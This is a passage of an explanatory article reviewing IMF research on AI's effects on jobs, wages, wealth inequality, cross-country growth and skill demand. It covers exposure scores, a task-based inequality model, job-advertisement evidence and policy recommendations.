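For the January 2024 note, Tavares, Cazzaniga and six colleagues applied the exposure and complementarity scores from the 2023 paper to 142 countries, using employment data from the International Labour Organization. They again counted jobs with above-median exposure as highly exposed, and found that about 40 percent of the world's workers hold such jobs.

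| Country group | Highly exposed jobs | With high complementarity | With low complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% | 33% |
| Emerging markets | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% | 18% |

The averages hide large differences. Among low-income countries, the share of workers in jobs with low exposure ranges from 54 to 96 percent.

These figures are not forecasts of job losses, because AI may assist people in jobs with high complementarity, such as judges, rather than replace them. Even in these jobs, employers may need fewer people if AI makes some professionals much more productive. The team assumed that industries stay the same size and jobs keep the same tasks, so the estimate suits the short to medium term.

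The 40 percent figure is the share of the world's workers in the more exposed half of occupations. Because the cutoff is the median occupation, half of all occupations count as highly exposed however capable AI becomes, and the figure would barely change if AI doubled in ability. It was therefore a poor guide to AI's progress when Georgieva cited it in October 2026.

### Differences between workers and countries

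Workers in jobs at risk from AI may be able to move to safer ones. Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility*, studied past job changes among workers in Brazil and the UK. According to the January 2024 note, 43.7 percent of college-educated workers in Brazil and 29.8 percent in the UK switch occupations in a year. When they leave exposed jobs with low complementarity, more than a third go to jobs with high complementarity, often early in their careers and for better pay. In Brazil, workers without a degree more often moved from exposed, low-complementarity jobs to less exposed ones that paid less. AI may remove the clerical and junior jobs in which young graduates start. These moves also took place before AI had much effect on labor markets, so they may be harder in future.

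Low-paid women may be especially vulnerable. *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the earlier finding that women are more exposed to AI than men in most countries. It also found that in the jobs AI is more likely to replace, the lowest-paid women more often leave the labor force, so unemployment figures would not count them.

AI could also widen the gap between countries. In *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), Tavares and six co-authors used an IMF model of the world economy to estimate AI's effects based on countries' exposure, preparedness, and access to AI chips, data and technology. They measured preparedness with an index from the 2024 note that covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. They estimated that over a decade AI would raise world GDP by between 1.3 and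 nearly 4 percent, and US GDP by between 1.9 and 5.6 percent. Advanced economies could gain up to twice as much as low-income countries. With limited access to the technology, the United States would gain more than three times as much as low-income countries. Better preparedness would narrow these differences but not remove them.

The model does not include unemployment, so these results provide little information about jobs. Georgieva's more recent figure for the growth boost, around half a percentage point a year, would add up to about 5 percent over a decade, above the team's range. The preparedness index is also used outside the Fund. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, uses it to measure the readiness of 56 economies.

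### Wage inequality and wealth inequality

Some people expect AI to make the rich richer, and others expect it to narrow inequality by replacing well-paid office workers. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) found that both could happen at once, because inequality would widen mostly in wealth and narrow mostly in wages.

They used the Wealth and Assets Survey, which records what British households earn and own. Their sample covers 28,588 employees between April 2016 and March 2020. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and classed the highest-ranked ones, covering up to 30 percent of all hours worked, as exposed. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income had an exposed job, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. Earlier automation, which mostly replaced routine tasks, had the opposite pattern. High earners also had the most wealth and kept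 more of it in assets such as shares, which could rise in value because of AI.

The team then built a task-based model, adapted from one by the economists Moll, Rachel and Restrepo. Each percentile of the income distribution is a separate sector, and workers cannot leave theirs. The wage in sector z is

w_z = (1 − α_z) × (η_z / l_z) × Y

α_z is the share of the sector's tasks done by capital, which includes AI. η_z is the sector's weight in the economy, l_z is its labor and Y is total output. AI lowers wages by raising α_z, but it also raises Y, which helps everyone.

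Suppose, as an invented example, that AI raises output by 10.6 percent and that capital starts with 40 percent of the tasks in every sector. For a cleaner, capital's share rises to 41 percent. The cleaner's wage is multiplied by 0.59/0.60 and by 1.106, so it rises by almost 9 percent. For a financial analyst, capital's share rises to 50 percent, and the same calculation gives a wage cut of about 8 percent, which narrows the gap between their wages.

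Wealth inequality still rises because AI increases the demand for capital. In the model, the supply of capital doesn't fully catch up even in the long run, so owners earn a higher return. Most of this extra income goes to high earners, and for those at the very top it more than makes up for lost wages. This result depends on an artificial assumption that households have a 4.5 percent chance each year of losing all their wealth. The assumption stands in for real obstacles to building up capital, such as technology becoming obsolete.

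The table shows changes in the Gini coefficient and capital's share of income in percentage points, and changes in output and average wages in percent.

| | Automation, 1980–2014 | AI, baseline | AI with complementarity | AI when firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Capital's share of income | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
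| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

For the two middle columns, Rockall and colleagues assumed that by 2048 AI would raise capital's share as much as that share rose in the UK between 1980 and 2014. These results therefore show what would happen if AI were as big a change as automation, and don't predict how big it will be.

The fall in wage inequality is much less certain than the rise in wealth inequality. It almost disappears when AI both replaces some of high earners' tasks and makes them more productive. In the January 2024 note's early version of the model, wage inequality rose when there was strong complementarity between AI and workers. In that scenario, total income fell by 2 percent for low-income workers and rose by almost 8 percent at the top. Wealth inequality rose in every scenario of both versions.

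For the last column of the table, the team built on Tavares's theory with Drozd and assumed that firms adopt AI only where it saves more than it costs, rather than wherever it can do a task. The savings are largest where wages are high, and AI is suited to the work of well-paid people, so firms adopt much more of it and wealth inequality rises by nearly twice as much. To get this result, the team assumed that the cost of adopting AI would fall by 80 percent, as the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots in the UK did between 1980 and 2014.

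Because firms in the model choose how much AI to use, a tax can change that choice. The team modeled a 15 percent tax on capital, with the revenue paid out equally to all households. It lowered the wealth Gini by 3.74 points and, counting the payments, the wage Gini by 3.44. But it also cut output by 26.9 percent, more than AI had added. The tax falls on all capital, not only AI, so it also discourages firms from using older machines. That is a very large loss for a 15 percent tax, and I would be wary of relying on the estimate outside this model.

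 The team left the question of the best tax to future research.

In the model, workers can lose tasks and pay but not their jobs, and they cannot retrain for another occupation. The model also leaves out new products and occupations, and Rockall and colleagues acknowledged that this omission could make the effects on workers look worse than they will be.

### New skills and employment

For the January 2026 note, Jaumotte and colleagues studied what employers have been asking for by analyzing millions of online job advertisements from six countries, collected by the data company Lightcast. They counted a skill as new if less than 1 percent of the US advertisements listing it between 2010 and 2024 dated from the first two years of that period. About one in ten advertisements in advanced economies lists at least one new skill, compared with about one in twenty in emerging markets. The share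 of US advertisements listing AI skills rose from under 1 percent before 2015 to almost 5 percent in 2025.

Job advertisements that list a new skill offer 3 to 3.4 percent more pay in the US and the UK than others for the same occupation, industry, county and year. The premium therefore doesn't arise simply because new skills are more common in better-paid occupations, though it could still partly reflect better employers. Among AI skills, the US premium is above 8 percent for building AI systems but about 2 percent for using them.

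New skills in general also seem to help local economies. When the share of job advertisements listing new skills rises by one percentage point in a US region, wages rise by 2.3 percent and employment by 1.3 percent. The gains go mainly to high-skill and low-skill occupations, with no significant benefit for middle-skill occupations.

By contrast, the team found no gain in overall employment from AI skills, and a loss in occupations that are exposed to AI but have low complementarity with it. Five years after AI skills appear, a region with one percentage point more demand for them has 6.3 percent less employment in these occupations than other regions. Demand actually rose by 0.57 points, which is how the note's summary arrives at 3.6 percent. That figure is a gap between regions, so it does not mean that 3.6 percent of these workers lost their jobs. The job advertisements end in mid-2025,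 so the five-year result must come from places where AI skills had appeared by 2020, before ChatGPT, and is evidence more about earlier AI than today's.

In October 2026 Georgieva wrote that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market". This is compatible with the note if it refers to total employment. Exposed jobs with low complementarity make up about 30 percent of US employment, so a 3.6 percent shortfall in them equals about 1 percent of all jobs. Growth in other jobs could easily offset that, and a comparison between regions cannot give a national total anyway. Taken literally, her statement is too strong, because the same article cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific in which employer demand fell by about 10 percent in highly exposed occupations. A stable total can also hide problems for people early in their careers. Jaumotte and colleagues cite a US study that found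 a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release.

### Talks and policy recommendations

Tavares has presented this research to several audiences, but little of what she said is on record. On March 14, 2024, she presented the note by Cazzaniga and colleagues at the London School of Economics. One of the discussants was Christopher Pissarides, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in economics for research on markets where buyers and sellers, or workers and employers, take time to find each other. *AI in the labour market*, an event page from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, lists her on a panel with speakers from Accenture, the European Trade Union Institute and the European Commission. Neither event's page quotes her, and both descriptions closely follow the note.

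In her slides for the IMF Statistical Forum in November 2024, which are blunter than the note in places, Cazzaniga and colleagues warn that AI may greatly increase inequality within and between countries, and that disruption to jobs could cause social unrest. The clearest text under her own name is the March 2025 VoxDev article about jobs in emerging and developing economies. It opens by weighing "optimism about its potential to spur productivity gains" against concerns about "widespread job displacement", the same balance as in the joint papers.

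The teams' policy advice depends on how prepared a country is. The 2024 note recommends that advanced economies and the more developed emerging markets invest in AI innovation and update their regulation, while poorer countries build digital infrastructure and skills first. It recommends safety nets and retraining everywhere. The 2026 note makes five broader recommendations:

- Help workers move between occupations and regions, including through affordable housing and remote work.
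- Restrict non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining rivals, and monitor mergers that could concentrate talent in a few firms.
- Make retraining available throughout people's careers.
- Teach skills that complement AI, and expand apprenticeships and career guidance for young people.
- Strengthen social protection and unemployment insurance.

Priorities again differ by country. In Brazil, Sweden and the Netherlands, demand for new skills is high relative to supply, so the team puts training first. Ireland, Poland and Australia have plenty of suitable graduates and need more firms that can use them.

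The note offers only indirect evidence for these policies. It compares places that already had different institutions and does not estimate what would happen if a government changed them. In one comparison, US regions with more generous unemployment insurance saw smaller employment gains from new skills. The note still recommends stronger insurance, but proposes combining it with effective retraining to address this problem.
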